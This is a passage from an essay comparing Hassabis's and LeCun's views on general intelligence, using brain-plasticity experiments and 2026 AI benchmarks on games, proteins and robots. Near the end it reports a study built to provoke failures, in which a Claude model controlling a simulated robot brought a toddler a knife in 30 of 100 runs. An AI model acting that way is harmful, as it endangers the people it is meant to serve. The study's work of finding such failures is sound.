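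A system's starting knowledge also matters, because a program that already contains everything about chess can "learn" it instantly. Chollet's formula accounts for this by giving lower scores to systems that rely on more built-in knowledge and experience. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is most similar to his, and they mention efficiency under "realistic resource constraints", but they give no formula. They also reject his view that researchers should compare machines specifically with human intelligence, because they consider human performance a poor guide to what machines could achieve.

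#### Specialists and architectures

Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to outperform generalists, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorem and partly because specialization is common in nature and in markets. They argue that an organism with traits for many environments never has the best combination for any one of them, and that companies that aren't good enough at what customers want disappear.

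They don't think this conflicts with the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. As computing power grows, they say, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still benefit from specializing in proteins. AlphaZero's developers, for example, gave it no chess strategy but trained each network on only one game.

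Goldfeder and colleagues also recommend the kind of AI that LeCun favours, world models, which predict the consequences of actions. They warn that a language model's errors build up as it writes. If each step has a 1% chance of a fatal error, the chance of completing 100 steps without one is about 37%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and the model never corrects them, so it is a poor guide to a system that checks its work. They acknowledge that SAI doesn't require any particular architecture, and someone could accept the definition without accepting LeCun's views on language models.

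### How far "adaptable" differs from "general"

SAI and Hassabis's general intelligence are both defined by what a system can learn. The main differences are that Hassabis includes every computable task and sets no time limit, while Goldfeder and colleagues include only human tasks and other useful ones, and want the system to learn them quickly and outdo people.

The difference over speed is smaller in practice, because the abilities Hassabis listed at Davos as still missing from AI systems mostly involved learning from limited experience. His colleague Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead work on Google's Gemini models, made a similar point in 2026. He said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still couldn't learn from experience, according to The Decoder. DeepMind's leaders evidently don't regard unlimited time and data as enough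 when they judge real systems.

LeCun's limits are therefore the right ones for judging how useful a system is or how soon it could do a job, but they don't make "general" the wrong word. A learner that could master any human job in a week would be general under limits of time and memory, and most people would call it general without asking whether it could also learn functions with no pattern.

How much narrower SAI is depends on the meaning of "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave for others to define. They say the word is meant to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless tasks, and they mention economic value and social agreement as possible meanings. If utility means whatever people currently value, SAI has the kind of human-centred standard they criticize in other definitions. If it means usefulness to any agent in any environment, the range of tasks becomes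 almost as wide as Legg and Hutter's.

The tasks that are useful also change over time. Learning to see through a scrambled optic nerve, for example, would be useful only if someone had one. A system that could learn only the tasks that are useful today would fail when other tasks became useful. To stay adaptable, it would have to be able to learn things that nobody yet has a use for, which is much of what Hassabis means by general.

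## What experiments show about the flexibility of the human brain

Hassabis says the brain's architecture can learn almost anything, while LeCun says its wiring suits it to a narrow range of tasks. Researchers have tested these ideas by changing the signals that reach an animal's brain and by giving people tasks that evolution did not prepare them for.

### Ferrets that saw with auditory cortex

The best-known evidence for flexibility comes from ferrets. In a study published in 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur examined ferrets with redirected vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Signals from the eyes normally pass through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, on their way to the visual cortex. Surgery on newborn ferrets made nerve fibres from the eyes grow into the part of the thalamus that handles hearing, which then sent visual signals to the auditory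 cortex. The surgeons did this on only one side of the brain.

The auditory cortex on that side developed some features of visual cortex. It formed a map of the retina, and patches of its cells responded best to lines at particular angles.

The researchers trained the ferrets to respond one way to a light and another way to a sound. They also destroyed the normal visual pathway on the rewired side, so that a light in one part of the ferrets' view could reach the cortex only through the new connections. The ferrets still responded to it as a light, not as a sound. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex too, the ferrets became much worse at detecting the light but could still detect sounds.

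The ferrets could also tell fine stripes from coarse ones, though their vision through the new pathway was less sharp than normal. According to the Pallas lab, later experiments by Yuting Mao showed that the rewired cortex became worse at processing sound, its original function.

These results support Hassabis, because cortex that evolved for hearing became useful for vision. They don't test LeCun's scrambled optic nerve example, because the new pathway kept signals from neighbouring points of the retina together.

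### Whether the cortex gained a new function

In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue that no part of the cortex ever takes on a truly new function, even early in life. (John Krakauer, a neuroscientist, is not the Krakauer who compared language models.) To count as reorganisation, they say, a change must involve a new input and a computation that the area doesn't perform in an ordinary brain, and both must affect behaviour.

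The ferrets' auditory cortex clearly received a new input. But Makin and Krakauer point out that an animal can detect a light without using the angles of lines, so the behavioural tests don't show that the new angle-sensitive patches did anything. Telling fine stripes from coarse ones is harder, but it doesn't require judging angles either. The original researchers themselves suggested that the main sensory areas perform "similar, stereotypical operations" on whatever signals they receive. Makin and Krakauer add that nobody knows whether the ferrets would have seen anything if the fibres had led to the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure.

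If Makin and Krakauer are right, each area of the cortex has a fixed set of operations, which sounds like LeCun's view. But an operation that works on both light and sound is fairly general. A brain could also learn many different tasks without any area changing its function, just as a computer can run a new program without changing its chips.

Experiments on kittens raise a different problem for Hassabis. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one of each kitten's eyes shut just before it would normally have opened, and left it shut for several months. When they reopened the eye, the kittens saw very badly with it, and most of the cells they recorded in the visual cortex responded only to the other eye. Closing an adult cat's eye had much less effect. Makin and Krakauer don't count the change in the kittens as reorganization, because most cells in a normal kitten's visual cortex already respond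 to both eyes.

Hassabis allows a learner as much data as it needs, but he doesn't mention when the data must arrive. The kittens' sight stayed poor long after the eye had opened and visual data had become plentiful. Later experiments largely reversed the damage by making kittens use both eyes together, but a brain that misses an experience early in life may still need special conditions, not just more time, to make up for it.

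Children who have a stroke around the time of birth show a similar mixture of flexibility and limits. Some develop normal language after damage to the left side of the brain, which usually handles most language processing, by relying on the matching areas on the right. But scans show that these areas are also active during language tasks in healthy people, so Makin and Krakauer see a change in how much each side contributes rather than a new function. Most children who have such strokes recover poorly and have lifelong difficulties with movement, thinking or behaviour.

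### Amputation and blindness

The adult brain's map of the body seems to be very stable. In early experiments on monkeys, the area that normally responds to the hand began to respond to the face after the animals lost feeling in an arm. Many researchers concluded that the face had taken over the unused space. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* by scanning three adults before they lost an arm and for up to five years afterwards.

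In the scanner, the participants tapped their fingers and pursed their lips. After the amputation, they could still feel the missing hand and tried to move its fingers. The researchers trained a program on scans from before the operation to tell which finger a person was moving. In the participants' last scans, its accuracy for the missing fingers ranged from 67% to 90%, which was better than chance. The brain's lip area had not spread into its hand area. Scans of 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier looked much the same.

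The study followed only three people, but it began before the operation, so it avoids the main weakness of earlier work, which compared amputees with other people. Injuries that leave the hand in place can alter its map. *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps* reports unusual finger maps in 21 patients whose hand nerves surgeons had repaired, compared with 30 other people. The maps probably differ because the nerve fibres grew back in the wrong places, and the circuits in the cortex may have changed little. The nerve study found no convincing link between the altered maps and how well the patients' hands worked.

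Development before birth seems to allow larger changes. *Global remapping of the sensory homunculus emerges early in childhood development* reports that in people born without a hand, the brain area for the missing hand responded more than usual to the feet, legs, torso, arm and lower face. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on age, so it was already present in the children.

None of this evidence directly measures what a brain can learn. Amputation removes a source of signals but doesn't give the brain a new task. An adult whose brain has a completely stable map of the hand can still learn the violin.

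Blindness provides a better test, because blind people have to do many things without sight that other people do with it. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the visual cortex of people blind from birth becomes active when they read Braille, listen to sentences or do mathematics. It responds more strongly to speech when the grammar is more complicated, and people with stronger responses do better on grammatical tasks.

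Makin and Krakauer suggest that many such responses in blind people's visual cortex come from weak signals that also reach the visual cortex in sighted people, and that blindness only amplifies these signals. In one experiment, magnetic pulses to the back of the head doubled the mistakes blind people made in reading Braille. Makin and Krakauer warn that the effects of repeated pulses spread to other brain areas, so this result may not show that the visual cortex helps with reading.

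Xiao and colleagues accept the strict definition of reorganization as reasonable, but they don't think amplification can explain why the visual cortex responds to grammar or to the difficulty of a sum. They concede that nobody has conclusively shown that it performs an entirely new computation. If later experiments prove that the visual cortex can process grammar, that will be much stronger evidence for Hassabis than the ferret experiments, because seeing and hearing have more in common with each other than either has with grammar.

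*A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* (2024) links these changes to ordinary learning. A sighted baby learns to recognize her father's face, while a blind baby learns the sound of her father's footsteps. On this view, an unusual brain may result from learning unusual skills as well as from losing a sense.

### Learning to see by touch and sound

Sensory substitution gives people information from one sense through another. In the 1960s Paul Bach-y-Rita built a chair with 400 vibrating points in its back, which turned the picture from a television camera into a pattern of vibrations on the sitter's back. After practice, blind people could use it to recognize everyday objects such as a telephone. Like the ferrets' new pathway, the chair kept neighbouring points of the picture next to each other.

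People vary in how well they learn to use such devices. Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues (2021), in *Human click-based echolocation*, cite a study in which blind people did better than sighted people after four sessions with a device that turned pictures into touch. They also cite a study in which older people were worse than younger people at learning to find their way around a virtual space with a device.

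Norman and colleagues' own experiment was about echolocation, the use of echoes to detect objects. It is directly relevant to LeCun's case because Goldfeder and colleagues name echolocation as a task that many animals can perform but humans can't do "at a high level".

Some blind people are already good at echolocation, which they do by clicking with their mouths and listening for the echoes. In *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance*, Thaler, De Vos and colleagues (2019) tested eight blind people who had echolocated daily for more than three years. They could detect a 3 cm change in the distance of a disc half a metre away, and a 7 cm change at a metre and a half.

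Norman and colleagues tested whether beginners could learn echolocation by training 14 sighted and 12 blind people, aged 21 to 79, who had rarely or never used it. Each person had 20 sessions of two to three hours over ten weeks. The sighted people wore blindfolds when they practised outside the laboratory. In one test, participants clicked at two discs to find the larger one. In another, they worked out which of four ways a long board was tilted.

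| Test | Guessing | First session, all | Last session, all | Last session, sighted | Last session, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the larger disc | 50% | 54% | 79% | 84% | 74% |
| Identify the board's tilt | 25% | 38% | 69% | 76% | 62% |

These averages understate the improvement, because the researchers moved people farther from the objects once they did well. Without clicking, people never did better than chance at choosing the larger disc, so they must have been using the echoes. Three blind experts found the larger disc 91% of the time from a metre away.

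The sighted group may have done better on the discs because most of its members were younger. Neither age nor blindness had a clear effect on how much people improved. Three months later, all the blind participants said the training had helped them get around, and 83% said it had made them more independent, though these were their own judgements.

Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people can't echolocate at the highest level, since no amount of practice will let a person catch moths in the dark as a bat does. But echolocation is a poor example of a task outside the human range, because ordinary adults can learn to use it in 40 to 60 hours. On the metric that separates generality from capability, people's inferiority to bats is a limit on their capability. The training relied on a sense that people already have, so it doesn't show that they could learn from a signal they couldn't detect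 or convert into a form they can sense.

### The limits of working memory

Working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds, is one of the clearest limits on human thought. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. When they can't rehearse or group the items, they usually remember only about four.

Practice can improve performance on one task without enlarging short-term memory. In the late 1970s, K. Anders Ericsson and his colleagues trained a student for more than 230 hours to remember lists of digits, and the number he could recall rose from seven to nearly 80. He was a keen runner and learned to remember groups of digits as race times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could recall only about six, because the skill he had developed was specialized for digits.

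A chimpanzee named Ayumu seemed to have an ability that people lack. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University tested him on numerals that appeared briefly in random places on a touchscreen before white squares covered them. He had to touch the squares in the order of the numbers they hid. When five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second, he was right about 80% of the time, while university students managed about 40%.

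But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice on the same task, and they became as accurate as Ayumu. The original result therefore showed only what people could do without training. Many of Yampolskiy's examples had the same weakness.

Some chimpanzees are also very fast at a related task that doesn't involve remembering hidden numerals. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* compares four chimpanzees with five untrained adults at touching four numerals in order. The people took about a second to respond to one-digit numerals and a second and a half to two-digit ones. Ayumu and Cleo took about 0.7 seconds for both, but the other two chimpanzees slowed down for two-digit numerals much as people did. As in 2007, the chimpanzees had experience that the people lacked.

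Spearman's *g* is derived from correlations between people's scores on different tests, including tests of working memory. If everyone's memory span doubled, those correlations could stay the same even though people could learn things that had been too difficult for them before. So we can't use *g* to determine how general human intelligence is.

### Learning arbitrary rules

LeCun's counting argument is about Boolean functions, and psychologists have studied how people learn small ones since 1961, when Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published experiments with eight objects that differed in three ways. An object might be black or white, square or triangular, and large or small, so each corresponds to a string of three bits. Participants saw one object at a time, guessed whether it belonged to category A or B, and then learned the answer.

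Of the 256 Boolean functions of three bits, 70 put four objects in each category. As *A boundedly rational model for category learning* explains, these 70 groupings come in only six types, because many, such as "black objects" and "large objects", differ only in which feature has which role. The table gives an example of each type and the length of its shortest formula, counted as the number of feature mentions, using only "and", "or" and "not".

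| Type | Example of category A | Groupings of this type | Shortest formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Black objects | 6 | 1 |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | 6 | 4 |
| III | Large black objects and white squares | 24 | 4 |
| IV | Objects with at least two of the features black, square and large | 8 | 5 |
| V | Black objects except the large square, plus the large white square | 24 | 6 |
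| VI | Objects with exactly one or all three of the features black, square and large | 2 | 10 |

People usually find Type I easiest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V, and Type VI hardest. *Bidirectional Influences of Information Sampling and Concept Learning* attributes much of this order to the number of features people have to consider. It also notes that in Types III to V, one strategy works for all but one member of each category. Type VI has no such shortcut, so people more or less have to memorize every object.

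The order is surprising because every type has eight objects and eight answers, so someone who memorized them one by one would find all the types equally hard. Psychologists often take the differences in difficulty as evidence that people look for rules, according to *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, which repeats the experiment online. But in 2013 Kenneth Kurtz and his colleagues found that Type II was not reliably easier than Type IV unless the instructions encouraged people to find a rule.

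In 2000 the psychologist Jacob Feldman extended the research to dozens of categories with three or four features. He found that people made more mistakes on categories whose shortest formula was longer. A category also tended to be easier when it contained fewer objects than its opposite, even though the two had formulas of the same length. Together, these factors explained about half of the variation in difficulty.

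Feldman's method didn't always find the shortest formula. He gave Types III, IV and V a length of 6 each, but Ronaldo Vigo showed in 2006 that Types III and IV have the shorter formulas listed in the table. With this correction, the formulas for Types II and III are equally long, although people usually find Type II easier. Formula length therefore predicts difficulty well but doesn't fully explain it.

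It also depends on the choice of language, as Kolmogorov complexity does. In a language with "exclusive or" (one of two things is true but not both) as a basic operation, Type VI needs only three mentions of a feature, while Type III still needs four. A learner that thought in such a language could find Type VI easier than Type III, but people find Type III easier. So people have a built-in or learned preference for some simple rules over others, as LeCun would expect. In these experiments, the preference slows people's learning of some rules but doesn't prevent it.

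People may not need an internal language of logic to have this preference. *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts* compares predictions of how much effort it would take to learn the same categories with such a language and with a simple neural network. It finds that the two predictions are correlated, at least for categories with no more than four features.

The experiments therefore show that people can learn small arbitrary rules, even ones of no use to them, though more complex rules are harder to learn. This is some evidence of generality under limits, but only for rules with few features. Each extra feature doubles the number of objects, and a rule without a pattern can be learned only by memorizing the answer for every object. Seeing every object once, at one a second and without sleep, would take about 17 minutes with ten features, 34 years with 30 and 136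 years with 32. By LeCun's estimate of its memory, a brain could store any rule with up to 51 features, so a person's lifespan is a much tighter limit than memory.

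## What the performance of AI models in 2026 shows

In his December 2025 post, Hassabis held that both brains and foundation models could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. No benchmark can confirm or refute this, because a benchmark is a finite list of tasks that a model attempts with limited resources. Benchmarks can, however, measure how wide a range of tasks a model handles with the resources it has. That range grew a great deal during 2026, though very unevenly.

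### Games without instructions

LeCun thinks intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without prior training. The Decoder reports that in 2026 he suggested current language models aren't intelligent by that standard. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, comes about as close as any test to applying that standard. It belongs to a series of tests Chollet devised.

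Each task is a small video game on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to try actions to see what they do, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine the same mechanisms into harder puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the games use no language and rely only on "Core Knowledge", basic ideas such as objects and numbers that people acquire very early.

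The score depends on efficiency as well as success. According to *Schema* (2026), it compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number a first-time human player took. Later levels count for more. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an agent that takes 40 actions where the human took 20 gets a quarter of the credit for that level. A score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that a model finished 70% of the games.

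| Date (2026) | Model | Test setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models of the time | At launch | Under 1% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Standard | 79% |

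The November scores on the standard setup come from two posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), which quotes ARC Prize, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). In March, the best models scored below 1%, while human testers could solve every game.

The setups differ in their harness, the software that passes the game's screen to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits OpenAI's harness with the jump from 62.7% to 99.9%.

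It isn't clear which of the two scores is fairer. The people who set the human baseline could fully use their eyes and memory, so a model with a clumsy way of keeping track of the game has a handicap that has little to do with its intelligence. But a harness adapted to one company's models is also a kind of help. The same model can look much more or less general depending on its harness, as a person can with or without paper.

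A model can be efficient in its actions and still be expensive to run. ARC Prize put the cost of the 62.7% run at $26,000. If that covered all 55 of the unpublished games ARC Prize reserves for such tests, the cost was about $470 a game, much more than most people would charge to play one.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed by how Astra played. His *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's description of one game, in which the model wrote compact notes on the level, the position of a hub and the lengths of the moving parts, and worked out what each control did. Marcus had argued for years that AI systems need explicit models of this sort. He still denied that success on the benchmark proves general intelligence, despite the benchmark's name, and expected "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks.

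Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game from a few moves is good evidence of generality under limits. It counts in a system's favor under both Chollet's and LeCun's standards, and it is close to the ability to learn from a few examples that Hassabis found missing in January. But the designers adjusted the difficulty of the games by testing them on people, so the benchmark has the limitation Chollet noted in intelligence tests, and even a perfect score would not show how well a model handles tasks outside the human range.

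The games may also be less unfamiliar to models than they look. The test games are secret, so a model can't memorize their solutions, but ARC Prize published 25 others, and developers can practise on those or build more like them. Systems built for the benchmark can do well on it. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won the year's competition with 72.56%. The winning programs run offline, so they can't use a large commercial model. The competition has a different set of secret games, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with those in the table.

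### Questions that people find easy

Kelly and colleagues at Google took nearly the opposite approach in *Humanity's First Exam*, published on 24 November 2026. They collected 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question.

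Arithmetic explains some of that drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will be right three times in a row only 91% of the time. But people who find a question easy don't usually get it wrong when someone rewords it, and Hassabis has complained about this sort of lapse in models. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and obscure its worst.

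Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those questions than with text. This looks more like a specific weakness than a general lack of intelligence, and LeCun would expect such a weakness in systems that learned mainly from text. Because the exam consists of questions that models had failed, it is useful for finding weaknesses but not for estimating how common they are.

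### Proteins

In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues summed up their case for specialization by writing that the AI that folds proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry". They thought a system that did both was highly unlikely to beat a specialist at either. By November, researchers had tested general-purpose models on tasks close to both.

On 24 November, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 reasoned and wrote ordinary code to work out three-dimensional shapes for small proteins meant to stick to a chosen target protein, as many drugs do. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), specialized models supplied the amino-acid sequences for these shapes and chose which designs to make. Of the 322 designs that reached the laboratory, 35 bound to their targets.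 Each of the five targets had at least one successful design, but more than half of the successes were for a single target.

The table compares OpenAI's models with specialized programs. Most of the figures come from a Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

| Task | Test | OpenAI's models | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design a protein that binds to a target | Laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2) | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
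| Design a protein around a fixed part | Computer | 43.7% (unreleased model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall fold | Computer | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fit a small molecule into a protein | Computer | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The 19% comes from RFdiffusion's original paper, not a side-by-side trial, so the comparison is rough. Still, RFdiffusion seems to be ahead on the only task in the table that ended with laboratory tests, and GPT-6.2 needed other specialist models to achieve its result. GPT-6.2 also scored slightly below RFdiffusion at designing around a fixed part, where only OpenAI's unreleased model scored higher than RFdiffusion. Memorized answers may have raised some of the scores on the computer tests.

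None of these tasks is protein folding in the strict sense of predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. That is AlphaFold's task, and oaoage lists it among the weaknesses of OpenAI's models, so the prediction about folding still holds if read literally. The wider expectation behind it is harder to defend, because a general-purpose model beat a purpose-built program at the closely related task of fitting molecules into proteins. A newer specialist might regain the lead, but the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't guarantee that.

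Goldfeder and colleagues could also discount a general model's success, because they make an exception for general systems with specialized parts. Many large language models already process different inputs in different parts of their network. If every success by a general model can count as hidden specialization, no result would contradict the prediction.

An experiment that Anthropic published in August suggests that a general-purpose model can coordinate specialist systems. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes how Claude chose for itself which protein-design programs to install, then ran them. Two outside laboratories made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27%) bound to their targets, and Claude found working designs for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend combining specialists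 into larger systems where necessary, with engineers arranging how they work together. In this experiment, a general-purpose model did that arranging for the programs that designed the proteins.

### Laundry

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026) gave each language model control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten household and industrial tasks included loading laundry into a washing machine. For each task, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

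GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts, while Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Astra was perfect at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. Navigation accounts for 40 of Astra's successes, so it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. No model got any laundry into the machine, and in 90 attempts the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack.

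The second half of the slogan has therefore not yet been refuted, though the test included no system specialized in laundry for comparison. The pattern of perfect scores in arithmetic and none in housework also fits Moravec's paradox. But the model does have real breadth, since the same model that designed binding proteins learned to use an abacus with a robot's hands after five practice attempts. AlphaZero needed a separately trained network for each board game.

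### LeCun's examples from the physical world

In July 2026 LeCun posted that "the G in AGI is nonsense", in reply to a remark by Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University and a co-author of Goldblum and colleagues' study of the no-free-lunch theorems. LeCun cited self-driving cars, household robots and continuous, noisy data. Text comes in discrete symbols, but a camera or a motor produces continuous values that are never quite accurate, so success with text may not carry over.

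Examples like these are a better argument against today's machines than against calling human intelligence general. A robot's failure to load a washing machine is striking because almost anyone can load one. The comparison works only if people have a wider range of abilities than the robot, which is what most people mean by "general".

Self-driving cars are the oldest of his examples and the least useful for judging foundation models. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) includes driving passengers among the jobs that specialized robots already do. This shows what engineers can achieve by concentrating on one job, which fits LeCun's case for specialization, but it isn't evidence that a general-purpose model could learn to drive with as little practice as a person needs.

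Household robots have improved faster. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, September 2026) described a real humanoid, directed by GPT-6 Astra, that tidied a kitchen it had never seen or been trained for. It gathered coffee bags and threw away cartons that had gone bad. It also fetched medicine that was out of sight, using pictures it had stored earlier. But Astra only chose among ready-made skills, such as walking somewhere, picking something up and opening a drawer, while other software moved the joints. Two successful errands also give little evidence of how often such a system would fail.

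Comparisons with specialized robot models give mixed results. A Chinese report, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, describes an October test in simulation. Four general-purpose models were far ahead of the specialized ones at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialized model called Paimon at handling objects, in tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one attempt, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the testers told it to hold the handles. However, Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite two other studies in which Astra beat the best specialized models at handling objects.

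By 23 November, language models held the top two places in an index of robot-control tests run by the evaluation company Playground. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) reports that on five benchmarks the best system could do 43% of the tasks reliably, in at least four attempts out of five. Three months earlier the figure was 25%, and a year before that it was 17%. Most tasks with real robots remain unsolved, and the machines are slow. Even so, these results count against the expectation of Goldfeder and colleagues that specialists would stay ahead where they had concentrated their effort.

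LeCun's point about noisy data has held up better. In the October test, all four general-purpose models did worse when the testers added noise to the images or blocked part of the camera's view. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found a related problem in December, when they tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in written scenarios and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't predict how often a household robot would do such a thing. But they show that a model can give the right answer in writing and still fail to act on it when it has to work from camera images.
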